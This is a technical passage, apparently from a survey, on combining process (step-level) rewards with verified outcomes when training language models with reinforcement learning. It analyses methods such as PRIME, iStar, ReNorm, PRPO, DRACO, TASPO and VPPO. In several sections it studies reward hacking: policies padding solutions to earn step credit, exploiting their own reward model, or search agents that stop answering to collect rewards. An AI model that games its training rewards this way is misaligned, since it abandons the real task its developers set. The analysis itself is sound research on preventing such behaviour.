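The second form follows because a language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token. Training $\pi_\phi$ to predict outcomes from $r(y)$ therefore also produces a reward for every token, and the sum of these rewards over a step's tokens is the step reward. This kind of PRM is called implicit. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step that is twice as probable under $\pi_\phi$ as under the reference model has a reward of $0.1\log 2$, or about 0.07.

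These rewards have a meaning beyond the arithmetic. By definition, $\pi_\phi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Adding this up over every way to finish the prefix $y_{\le t}$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\right].$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average of the final rewards that the reference model would reach from that prefix, weighted towards the highest. Each token's reward is the change in this value, so an implicit PRM rewards progress. The token rewards for a solution add up to its learned outcome reward, however many steps it has, so padding increases the total only if it raises that learned reward.

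The same paper found that further training on the *Math-Shepherd* step labels brought no improvement over outcome data alone.

Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards (PRIME) uses this idea during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the implicit PRM on each new batch of solutions, using a cross-entropy loss against their outcome labels. This loss raises $r(y)$ for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. The policy's advantage then combines the implicit step rewards with the outcome reward. As a baseline, PRIME subtracts the average reward of the other solutions in the group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

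D's wrong answer would therefore lower its total under the refitted PRM. But the outcome label constrains only the total, so the reduction may be spread over the whole solution instead of falling on the bad last step.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to agents that act over many turns in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*. Their method, iStar, scores a whole action at a time, including the reasoning before it, and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference:

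$$r_t = \beta\big[\log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)\big],$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action, $h_t$ is the task together with everything the agent has observed so far, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous policy. Instead of predicting success directly, the PRM learns from pairs of trajectories, one better than the other. With $R(\tau)$ as the sum of the step rewards in trajectory $\tau$, the loss is

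$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\tau^+) - R(\tau^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the better trajectory's total rises above the other's. iStar standardises the step rewards and the outcome rewards separately, then adds the two advantages.

On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, iStar raised the success rate from 77.4 per cent with outcome rewards alone to 86.5 per cent, while PRIME reached 81.5 per cent. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, iStar raised the success rate from 86.3 to 91.7 per cent.

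An ablation of iStar added the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing the advantage. It scored 81.3 per cent on WebShop, against 89.1 for iStar and 76.6 for outcome rewards alone, each in a single run. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that credit for intermediate actions should be gated by final success, but neither version has such a gate. Under iStar, a good action in a failed trajectory can still earn a positive step advantage and, if that is large enough, a positive total advantage. The ablation compares normalising the rewards before and after adding them, and supports normalising them separately in this setting.

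### When the answer check is wrong or silent

All these methods assume that the outcome is more reliable than the step scores. Exact-match grading can break that assumption by rejecting an equivalent answer, such as 1/2 when the reference is 0.5, or by accepting a lucky guess. It also requires a reference answer, and when every sampled answer is wrong, it gives them all the same score and so can't distinguish between the attempts.

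| Form of anchoring | Correct answer rejected | Right answer, flawed reasoning | Every answer wrong | No reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating by solution | no reward | reward reduced for weak steps | no signal | unusable |
| Gating by group | treated as wrong | treated as correct | PRM alone | unusable |
| Filtering | dropped if its steps score well | dropped if its steps score badly | no signal | unusable |
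| Centring | penalised, with a small adjustment | credited, with a bonus | PRM alone | unusable |
| Refitting | PRM learns to distrust good steps | PRM learns to trust bad steps | current PRM alone, if the group is used | PRM can score but can't learn |

Suppose exact match rejects A in the running example because of its format, leaving B as the only accepted answer. Gating by solution or by group gives A an advantage of −0.58, the same as C and D. Centring gives A −0.51 with $\lambda = 1$. If PROF keeps two of the four answers, it would drop A and D because their step scores are too high for answers marked wrong, and would train on B and C. Filtering does the least harm when exact match makes this kind of error, but it also leaves D unpenalised.

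Developers can reduce such errors by controlling the form of the answer. The prompt that generates SCOPE-RL's sub-questions requires a format instruction whenever an answer has several equivalent forms. Wrongful rejections also seem to be rare, judging by ProcessBench.

Lucky answers are a larger problem, especially on hard questions. Ye and colleagues give an example from their training data, a puzzle about finding a counterfeit coin. The solution weighs coins totalling 3 grams against coins totalling 8 grams, which gives the solver no information, yet it reaches the right number of weighings.

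If the PRM detects the mistake, SCOPE-RL can lower this solution's reward and PROF can remove the solution. VeriGate would give it full credit in a mixed group, whatever the PRM's score. Refitting has a longer-lasting effect because the false step becomes part of a positive training example and may score higher when it appears in other solutions. SCOPE-RL's first stage offers some protection because a correct main answer gets no reward unless all the sub-answers are also correct.

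On hard problems, every answer in a group is often wrong. Agrawal and colleagues found that after one epoch of GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still had no correct answer in its group for 39.9 per cent of MATH prompts and 78.2 per cent of prompts from the harder DAPO-MATH set. VeriGate and PROGRS both fall back on the PRM in these groups, so they remove the anchor on the problems where the PRM is probably least reliable. In a group with only C and D, PROGRS gives D a positive advantage, and VeriGate does the same for most of D's steps.

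The fallback can still help. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on MATH problems that the model had failed in every attempt, accuracy on MATH-500 was 20.0 per cent with outcome rewards, 35.0 per cent with VeriGate and 36.4 per cent with a plain product of PRM scores. On another measure, VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 with the Qwen PRM used in training and 0.14 with the independent *Math-Shepherd* PRM, while the product reward's solutions scored 0.51 and 0.03. VeriGate thus exploited its own PRM less, but both policies gave correct answers less than 2 per cent of the time. SCOPE-RL avoids this dependence on a PRM by using sub-questions whose answers a program can check, although another model has to write them first.

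If only some questions have reference answers, developers can anchor on those, as PURE does with a tenth of its problems. If none do, developers need another source for the outcome. In SOTOPIA, a test of social conversation, iStar treats a trajectory as positive when its goal score is above 6 out of 10. GPT-4o provides the scores used in evaluation. The best model's score on hard scenarios rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2 and 7 per cent, though the paper reports them as 14 and 48 per cent. This kind of anchor also risks the collapse that Tan and colleagues saw when they trained on a judge's grades alone.

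## Sign consistency: step credit that agrees with the outcome

Several anchoring methods can still give positive credit to some steps of a wrong solution. A stricter approach uses the verified outcome to set the sign of each step's credit, so step scores affect only the amount of credit or blame.

Developers can apply this rule to rewards or to advantages. Sign consistency means that step rewards are never positive in an incorrect trajectory and never negative in a correct one. Sign preservation means that step-level credit changes the size of the outcome-based advantage but never its sign. The difference matters because the policy update uses advantages, and subtracting a baseline can turn a positive reward into a negative advantage.

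Sign-consistent rewards can still give a correct solution a negative advantage. Suppose the reward for each step is its PRM score in a correct solution and its PRM score minus 1 in a wrong one, with another 1 added at the end for a correct answer. In the four-solution example, the totals are 3.6 for A, 4.7 for B and −1.0 for C. If D is replaced with a correct solution of ten steps that each score 0.9, its total is 10 and the group mean is about 4.3. A then gets a negative advantage even though its answer is right and all its rewards are positive. With outcome rewards alone, A's advantage would be positive.

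A critic can cause the opposite reversal. If it predicts a return of −1.6 at the start of C and C earns −1.0, C's first step has an advantage of +0.6.

Sign preservation can also hold without sign consistency. Adding each solution's mean step score to its outcome reward gives the wrong solution D a positive reward. But after group normalisation, the rewards of the original four solutions all have the same signs as they do with outcome rewards alone.

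### Step score plus outcome minus one

In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built sign consistency into the reward for agents that answer questions with a search engine. In each turn, the agent reasons, writes a query and receives passages from Wikipedia, until it gives an answer that can be checked by exact match. Their method, Principle Process Reward (PPR), uses a judge model to score each turn against written principles, such as whether the query was suitable and whether the agent needed to search. The score is the points awarded divided by the points available, so it lies between 0 and 1.

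PPR combines this score with the outcome through a rule called ReNorm. With $v_k$ as the score of step $k$, $R$ as the outcome reward, and $\bar v$ and $\bar R$ as their averages, ReNorm starts by centring both signals and adding them:

$$r_k = (v_k - \bar v) + (R - \bar R).$$

Xu, Li and colleagues then assume that both averages are about one half, which gives

$$r_k = v_k + R - 1.$$

A step in a correct trajectory therefore receives $v_k$, which is never negative, and a step in a wrong one receives $v_k - 1$, which is never positive. The outcome reward goes to the end of the trajectory.

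| Solution | Final answer | Step rewards | Total with outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.60 |
| B | correct | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 4.70 |
| C | wrong | −0.1, −0.1, −0.8 | −1.00 |
| D | wrong | −0.05 seven times, then −0.7 | −1.05 |

D ranked first when the step scores were simply summed, and now ranks last. ReNorm also has outcome dominance, because every correct solution totals at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. This holds for any step scores between 0 and 1, however inaccurate they are.

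ReNorm doesn't fix the ranking among correct solutions. B still scores higher than the cleaner A, and a correct solution with D's eight steps would total 7.95. Wrong solutions get the same totals as when 1 was subtracted from every step score, so the one-sentence solution E, with a total of 0, again scores higher than C and D.

A bad step in a successful trajectory also receives some positive reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is asked whether King Diamond or Bob Marley comes from Europe. It searches for the literal word "query" and retrieves a page about a Quaker practice. The judge gives this turn 1 point out of 6. The agent then answers correctly from memory, so the useless search receives a reward of 1/6 + 1 − 1, or about +0.17.

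### When the averages are not one half

Centring and sign consistency are compatible only if the average step score and the average outcome add up to 1. Suppose the average step score is 0.65 and the agent answers 10 per cent of questions correctly. Exact centring would subtract 0.75, so a step that scores 0.9 in a wrong trajectory would earn +0.15. If the agent answered 80 per cent correctly, exact centring would subtract 1.45, and a step that scores 0.4 in a correct trajectory would earn −0.05. ReNorm always subtracts 1, which keeps the signs right, but its rewards don't average zero in either example.

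This offset changes the incentive for length. Suppose a policy can add a step that scores $v$ and has no effect on its chance $p$ of answering correctly. The expected reward for that step is

$$p\,v + (1-p)(v-1) = v - (1-p).$$

A step increases the expected reward when its score exceeds the chance of failure. On a question that the policy answers correctly half the time, each padding step with a score of 0.95 adds 0.45 on average. D loses reward because its answer is wrong, but a policy that pads every solution still gains overall. When the chance of success is only 10 per cent, even a sound step that scores 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.1. ReNorm therefore tends to encourage padding on easy questions and early stopping on hard ones.

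The assumption did little harm in the published experiments. The search trajectories that Xu, Li and colleagues collected for a benchmark had a mean step score of 0.652, and their trained agents answered about 40 per cent of test questions correctly. These figures add up to roughly 1, although neither is one half.

The paper's appendix correctly shows that a step in a correct trajectory earns at least 1 more, on average, than a step in a wrong one, provided the judge does not score wrong trajectories higher. Its argument tying the training objective to accuracy fails because it equates the average centred reward with the covariance between step scores and correctness. The centred reward is the sum of two terms that each average zero, so its average is always zero, whereas the covariance is the average of their product.

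### Search agents trained with ReNorm

Xu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using PPO on questions from NQ and HotpotQA. Their judge was Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on about 2,000 scored trajectories. The table shows the agents' share of exact matches, averaged over NQ, HotpotQA and five other datasets.

| Training reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, best baseline | 0.327 | 0.381 |
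| Step scores from untuned Qwen3-8B | 0.329 | 0.349 |
| Step scores from Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.339 | 0.340 |
| PPR, base model | 0.357 | 0.390 |
| PPR, instruction-tuned model | 0.375 | 0.400 |

With the larger model, PPR's lead comes entirely from the three datasets of simpler questions. The other four datasets have questions that require several pieces of evidence, and step credit should help most there. On those four, the instruction-tuned agent averaged 0.316, below the best outcome-only baseline at 0.327. The 3B agent improved on both kinds of question.

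In the training curves for the 3B model on NQ, PPR's reward rose steadily, while the baselines either collapsed before 300 training steps or fluctuated severely. One of the unstable baselines used only outcome rewards, so step scores can't be the only cause of the instability.

An ablation kept the judge and changed how its scores entered the reward.

| Use of the step scores | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | Average |
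|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNorm | 0.441 | 0.594 | 0.437 | 0.491 |
| Summed into the outcome reward | 0.367 | 0.568 | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Rescaled to the size of the outcome reward | 0.377 | 0.548 | 0.384 | 0.436 |
| No normalisation | 0.359 | 0.553 | 0.240 | 0.384 |

The main results report 0.424 for the same agent on PopQA, instead of 0.437. The lower figure would reduce ReNorm's average to 0.486 but would not change the ranking. Most of the gap between the unnormalised version and the two other alternatives comes from PopQA, since all three score about the same on NQ and TriviaQA.

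The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of length. The agents could take at most two turns on simple questions and three on complex ones, and during training the 3B agent settled on one search per question. A policy with so few turns has almost no opportunity to pad, so B's unearned lead over A could not have caused a visible problem.

With a single search, ReNorm's return at the search turn is $(v + R - 1) + R = v + 2R - 1$, compared with $v + R$ without normalisation. A trained critic absorbs the constant −1, so the main remaining difference is that ReNorm counts the outcome twice when it credits the search. Its advantage in the ablation may therefore come from the heavier outcome weight. A run with raw step scores and a doubled outcome reward could test this.

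Invalid judge outputs complicate the comparison between judges. The fine-tuned judge almost always returned a readable score, while the two general models did so only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Xu, Li and colleagues note that such failures can keep rewards low and eventually make training collapse. If the code counts an unreadable verdict as 0, a good step gets 0 in a correct trajectory and the full −1 in a wrong one. On the researchers' benchmark, in which good and bad steps are roughly balanced, the fine-tuned judge was right 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 59.0 per cent for untuned Qwen3-8B. Because this gap is small, reliable formatting may explain more of PPR's gain than better judgement does.

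### Shifting process advantages

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, add the outcome signal to the advantage instead of the reward. Process Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO) first divides a solution at up to five points where the policy was especially uncertain about the next token, measured by entropy. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B then scores each segment, and every token in a segment with score $v$ gets the advantage

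$$A = \frac{v - 0.5}{0.289} + \big(R - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big).$$

The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for solutions longer than 1,024 tokens.

The paper describes this shift as aligning process rewards with outcomes, but the shift doesn't guarantee that a step's advantage has the same sign as the outcome term. The process term ranges from −1.73 to +1.73, so it can outweigh the outcome term. In the running example, the outcome term is +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. D's padding steps each have a process term of +1.56, so their final advantage is +0.56 and training reinforces them.

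The sign is even less reliable when most answers in a group are wrong. If one of eight solutions is correct, the outcome term for the other seven is only −0.25, so any of their segments that scores above about 0.57 gets a positive advantage. In a group with no correct answers and no length penalties, the outcome term is zero and the sign depends only on the PRM.

Ding and colleagues adopted the shift because training on process advantages alone had failed. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, responses shrank until they were short, meaningless strings. They call this premature collapse and hypothesise that accumulated negative advantages cause it. If the first $t$ tokens of a solution have an average advantage of $-a$ and the next token has an advantage of $+b$, the update lowers the probability of the whole sequence up to that point when $a\,t > b$. With 100 early tokens at −0.05 and a good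 token at +2, the total penalty of 5 outweighs the gain of 2. The policy becomes less likely to reach the good token, which the researchers interpret as pressure to stop early.

They acknowledge that their derivation is incomplete. It treats the gradients of different tokens as independent and equal in size, and it specifies no distribution for the PRM's scores. The result also does not establish the conclusion, because when one opening becomes less likely, its probability may go to other openings that are just as long. Subtracting a larger constant from every token's advantage would make many more solutions meet the condition but would not change the average update, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. Cheng and colleagues attributed similar collapses more directly to their PRM, which gave high scores to short, harmless responses that contained no solution.

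One ablation supports the narrower claim that the choice of normalisation affects stability. When Ding and colleagues normalised PRM scores with the mean and standard deviation of each batch of sampled solutions, peak accuracy on MATH was 64.0 per cent, close to the 64.4 per cent with fixed constants. But from the sixth epoch, accuracy fell to nearly zero, probably because scores bunch together as the policy improves. If scores average 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.03, an acceptable segment that scores 0.85 gets a normalised score of −4, whereas the fixed constants would give it +1.21.

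Dividing solutions at random points lowered accuracy to 2.4 per cent, and dividing them into equal-length segments gave 29.8 per cent. Both runs included the outcome term, so that term alone can't protect training from badly placed process credit.

The main results on the 500-problem MATH test set are close.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Outcome plus average PRM score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
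| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |

The smaller model solved 16 more problems when trained with PRPO than with GRPO, and the larger model solved 11 more. PRPO's lead over PURE, which uses the minimum step score, was one problem with the smaller model and three with the larger one.

### Dividing a fixed total

A simple way to avoid reversing the sign of the solution's advantage is to multiply it by a zero or positive weight at each step. If the weights also average 1, the average advantage stays the same.

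*DRACO* and a method called TASPO do this for agents that work over many turns. Since the step scores don't enter the trajectory's reward, adding approved steps can't raise a solution's total. A and B both keep an average advantage of +1, although B has more steps.

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tasks without an answer check. A judge, GPT-5.4, writes pass-or-fail criteria for each task and extends them after reading the policy's attempts. It then grades every attempt and cites the steps responsible for each verdict. Each attempt's reward is its passes minus its failures, divided by their sum, and GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage $A$ for each trajectory.

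To divide that advantage among the steps, DRACO calculates $Q_j$, the share of the criteria citing step $j$ that the trajectory passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average. The weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if $A$ is zero or positive and $1 - Q_j$ if $A$ is negative, so good steps get more of the credit and bad steps more of the blame. With $n_j$ as the number of tokens in step $j$ and $N$ as the total over all steps, each token in the step gets

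$$a_j = A\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}.$$

Multiplying each $a_j$ by $n_j$ and summing over the steps gives $\sum_j n_j a_j = AN$, the same total as in ordinary GRPO. A longer step does not get a larger share of this total, because the formula divides each step's share among its tokens.

The total is fixed, but individual advantages can become very large. If only one step has a non-zero weight, it receives the whole total. A 50-token step in a 5,000-token trajectory would then have 100 times its original advantage. In such cases, a mistaken citation by the judge could have a strong effect.

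DRACO preserves the sign of the judge's overall verdict, not of a verified outcome, so redistribution still reinforces a failed trajectory if the judge approves it.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. They tested it on AppWorld's normal and challenge tasks and on τ-bench's customer-service tasks for a bank. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

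| Training signal | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Verified outcome | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed criteria | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed criteria, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Changing criteria | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Changing criteria, step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

Step credit improved all three results when the criteria changed with the policy's attempts, but lowered two of them when the criteria were fixed. Perhaps general criteria are harder to trace to particular steps. The judge's strength also matters. When the policy model judged its own attempts, the full method completed 81.1 per cent of the normal tasks.

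### Bounded weights

*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the verified outcome and limits how far any weight can move from 1. Its method, TASPO, uses no PRM. An analyser model reads successful attempts at the same task and extracts guidance that fits the attempt being scored. The policy then recalculates the probability of each action it took, once with this guidance in its prompt and once without. An action is well supported if the guidance raises its probability more than it raises the probability of the other actions in the trajectory.

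Let $d_t$ be the average change in log-probability over the tokens of action $t$, minus the mean of these averages over the trajectory. The weight is

$$q_t = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{sign}(A)\,d_t}{\tau}\right), \qquad w_t = 1 + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(q_t - \bar q),$$

and the action's advantage is $A\,w_t$. The hyperbolic tangent keeps $q_t$ between −1 and 1, so the weights stay between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Subtracting the average $\bar q$ makes them average exactly 1. The factor $\operatorname{sign}(A)$ is necessary because a larger weight means more blame in a failed trajectory. Without it, TASPO would punish well-supported actions most.

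With the listed setting of $\epsilon = 0.4$, the weights range from 0.6 to 1.4. Even the best action in a failed trajectory therefore gets at least 60 per cent of the original penalty. Yang and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the advantages. The direction of the parameter update can still change, because different tokens have different gradients.

They report an average gain of 10.6 points over GRPO across three benchmarks and three models. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the success rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 74.2 to 86.3 per cent. A comparison of guidance sources suggests that most of this gain depends on the guidance itself. The success rate was 76.9 per cent with a generic description of the required skill, 79.2 per cent with a randomly chosen successful attempt, and 81.1 per cent with the most similar successful attempt.

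Giving each token its own weight, instead of sharing one weight across an action, lowered the success rate to 79.7 per cent. In another comparison, adding a separate loss that trained the policy to imitate its guided version gave 81.7 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for TASPO.

These figures are provisional. The paper leaves blanks for some settings in its main text and labels the sources of its results as "pending final-run verification". One competing method also has the same scores for the 1.7-billion and 7-billion-parameter models in eight question-answering columns and on both WebShop measures, which suggests a copying error.

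### Clipping an added term

A developer can also add step credit to the advantage and cap the part that opposes the outcome. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, do this in Contrastive Policy Optimization (CPO). Their signal $\delta$ is the change in a token's log-probability when the policy has the reference answer in its prompt. With $\alpha$ as the weight on this signal,

$$\tilde A = \begin{cases} A + \max(\alpha\delta,\,-\tfrac12 A) & A > 0\\[1mm] A + \min(\alpha\delta,\,-\tfrac12 A) & A < 0.\end{cases}$$

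The added term can cancel at most half the advantage. If $A = 1$ and $\alpha\delta = -3$, the result is 0.5. There is no limit when the term reinforces the advantage, so a token's credit or blame can grow well beyond the original advantage.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, cap the term in both directions. Their bonus $\Phi$ depends on how widely the model's internal activations spread over a solution and how that spread develops. The new advantage is

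$$\hat A = A + \min\!\big(\max(\Phi, 0),\ |A|/\kappa\big).$$

For any $\kappa$ above 1, the bonus is too small to reverse the advantage's sign. At $\kappa = 2$, the best value tested, it can raise an advantage of −1 to −0.5 or one of +1 to +1.5. Because the bonus is never negative, this method raises the average advantage, which TASPO and DRACO leave unchanged. Average accuracy on 15 mathematics benchmarks was about 2 points higher than with GRPO for both a Llama and a Qwen model. The bonus is the same throughout a solution, so this result supports capping the bonus but does not support step-level credit.

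The next table applies the step-level rules to the running example, using PRM scores in place of each method's own signal and assuming all steps have the same length. The clipped rule adds PRPO's process term.

| Rule | B, step scored 0.5 | C, step scored 0.9 | C, step scored 0.2 | D, padding step | D, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| PRPO's shift | +1.00 | +0.38 | −2.04 | +0.56 | −1.69 |
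| DRACO's weights | +0.68 | −0.30 | −2.40 | −0.38 | −5.33 |
| TASPO's weights | +0.91 | −0.92 | −1.16 | −0.98 | −1.17 |
| CPO's clipping | +1.00 | −0.50 | −2.04 | −0.50 | −1.69 |

Only PRPO reinforces steps in the wrong solutions. DRACO puts most of D's penalty on the last step, which helps if the PRM has found the real mistake but does harm otherwise. TASPO stays close to outcome-only training, so the step scores have little effect, whether or not they are accurate. All the sign-preserving rules still penalise the good steps in C, and this problem grows with the number of sound steps in failed solutions.

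The rules also differ in groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, where the outcome advantage is zero. Multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero, and Huang and colleagues' cap also becomes zero. CPO applies $\alpha\delta$ without a limit, so it can learn from these groups. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with CPO solved an average of 70.2 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts across seven benchmarks, compared with 62.5 per cent when trained with GRPO. CPO also has more information than a PRM that reads only the question and the solution, because $\delta$ uses the reference answer.

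Xu, Liu and colleagues tested how well $\delta$ identifies good and bad tokens by having the model finish solutions from the tokens that $\delta$ singled out. When the reference answer made a token at least ten times less probable, the continuations succeeded about 48 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent where the reference made no difference. Continuations from tokens that the reference made more probable succeeded at close to the baseline rate. The signal therefore detects bad tokens better than good ones. In a group where every answer is wrong, CPO reinforces the tokens with positive $\delta$, although this test found little evidence that they have a better chance of success.

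## Correct steps in failed solutions: the case against sign consistency

Solution C in the running example starts with two steps that the PRM scores at 0.9 and goes wrong at the third. A sign-preserving rule penalises all three steps, although it can penalise the good ones less. The objection to such rules has four parts:

- Failed solutions often contain correct early steps.
- A step's credit should follow its own contribution.
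- Sign consistency forbids positive credit in a failed solution.
- Sign consistency therefore discards the information that step rewards were meant to supply.

There is good evidence that failed solutions often begin with correct steps. *Save the Good Prefix* examined 3,000 failed solutions from the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, using a PRM to find the first error in each. At least one correct step came before the error in 88 per cent of them, and the correct opening made up 34 per cent of the steps on average. *InT* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of first errors came after the 50th step. An outcome penalty on such a solution discourages at least 50 correct steps along with the mistake.

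Steps after the first error are harder to classify. Jia and colleagues treat every later step as inheriting the error, so only the steps before it can count as correct. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disagree for tasks with independent parts. If a shopping agent has to buy lotion and picks body wash, its choice of scent loses value but its check on the price still holds.

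Their method credits each requirement that the agent meets. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the success rate was 84.2 per cent when they cancelled all credit that depended on an uncorrected error, 90.2 per cent when they left that credit unchanged, and 94.3 per cent when they reduced it moderately. Work after a mistake may therefore be useful, although the moderate reduction may have done best only because it tolerates labelling errors better.

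Contribution is a stricter test than correctness, since D's seven padding steps may all be correct but contribute nothing. *Save the Good Prefix* restarted a partly trained model from correct openings on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 to show that such openings are useful. On eight of the problems, at least one continuation from a correct opening succeeded, although all 32 full attempts had failed.

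This comparison favours the openings, because each one got 32 continuations, so a problem could get up to 1,024. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has an 85 per cent chance of failing 32 times in a row, but a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. So some of the eight successes could have occurred even if the openings made no difference.

Sign consistency still preserves some information about which steps are good, because DRACO's weights penalise C's mistake far more than its good steps. Good steps are also rewarded when they appear in successful solutions. Suppose half of all solutions to a question succeed, but 60 per cent of those that begin with C's first step do. With outcome advantages of +1 and −1, that step gets +0.2 on average. Outcome rewards therefore already favour good steps over many samples, and step scores mainly reduce the number of samples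 needed. This argument fails when the policy almost never succeeds.

### Why failures might deserve no positive credit

If a PRM scores every step as correct in a solution with a wrong answer, at least one of those scores is wrong, unless the answer check itself is wrong. Positive credit in failed solutions therefore goes disproportionately to steps that the PRM has overrated. This argument has less force for C, where the low score on the last step already explains the failure.

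A smaller penalty may also be enough to rank good steps above bad ones. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, use a stronger language model as a teacher, which locates the first mistake in each failed solution. Their rule starts from the ordinary GRPO advantages $A_{\text{cor}}$ and $A_{\text{inc}}$ for correct and incorrect solutions:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{in a correct solution}\\ \lambda A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{before the first mistake}\\ A_{\text{inc}} - b & \text{from the first mistake onward.}\end{cases}$$

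The offset $b$ makes the token advantages average zero across the group. The paper's abstract describes positive credit for the correct opening, but the main experiments use $\lambda = 0$, which gives the opening $-b$. With the typical value of $b$, about 0.05, that is a very small penalty. (If the flawed parts of wrong solutions are long enough, $b$ becomes negative and the opening does get positive credit.)

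The table shows results for Qwen3-4B with the strongest teacher, averaged over four mathematics datasets.

| Training rule | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7 | 1,279 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 0$ | 65.7 | 1,506 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 64.7 | 1,481 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 1$ | 64.0 | 1,959 |

When the teacher only judged whole solutions, accuracy was 62.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from locating the mistake. Adding positive credit for the opening lowered accuracy, and at $\lambda = 1$ it also made solutions much longer. On coding problems with a different student model, Phi-4-mini, locating the mistake made no difference with the same teacher.

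The most serious worry is that giving positive credit to steps in failed trajectories teaches a policy to collect that credit without completing the task. Before developing their main method, Chen and colleagues rewarded every turn before the first error in a failed trajectory. On ALFWorld, this improved success by 3.2 points over the same algorithm without the reward. On WebShop, it lowered the task score by 42 points, because an agent could earn credit for browsing correctly without buying anything. On a question-answering task with a search engine, success fell to zero, and 96 per cent of trajectories ended without an answer.

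This collapse can happen even when every step is scored correctly. Suppose a correct search is rewarded with 0.5, a right answer with 1 and a wrong answer with 0. If the agent has less than a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, another correct search gives it a higher expected reward.

Making the credit negative does not remove this incentive. If a correct search gets −0.05, a wrong answer −1 and a right answer +1, the agent still needs a 47.5 per cent chance of being right before answering has a higher expected reward than not answering. A better safeguard is to give the full penalty to any trajectory that never answers. Han and colleagues do this for solutions that exceed the length limit, and rules that only redistribute a fixed total penalty have the same effect.

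Chen and colleagues' later method still gives positive credit in failed attempts, but only for steps that meet a new requirement, so repeated or irrelevant steps receive none. For the search task, they also added a reward term for committing to an answer. On ALFWorld, the new method improved success by up to 10 points over the same baseline algorithm. Credit in failed attempts can therefore work when it measures progress towards a goal, but most mathematics problems have no comparable list of requirements.

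### Save the Good Prefix

*Save the Good Prefix* pays for correct openings in mathematics, using Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). The policy numbers its steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores them in every failed solution. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. Each token then gets the return

$$G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in a correct solution}\\ \alpha & \text{in the rewarded opening of a failed solution}\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere in a failed solution,}\end{cases}$$

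with $\alpha = 0.5$. To compute the advantage, VPPO averages the returns within each solution, averages those results across the group, and subtracts the group average from each token's return. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

VPPO gives a correct opening in a failed solution a positive advantage only when the group average is below 0.5. If the rewarded opening makes up a third of each failed solution, a group of eight meets this condition when it has three or fewer correct answers. When the average is above 0.5, VPPO penalises correct openings too, though less than the mistakes that follow them.

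The next table applies both methods to the running example. It assumes that all steps have the same length, that C and D each contain their first mistake in the last step, and that VPPO rewards the whole opening.

| Rule | A and B | C's good steps and D's padding | Last steps of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
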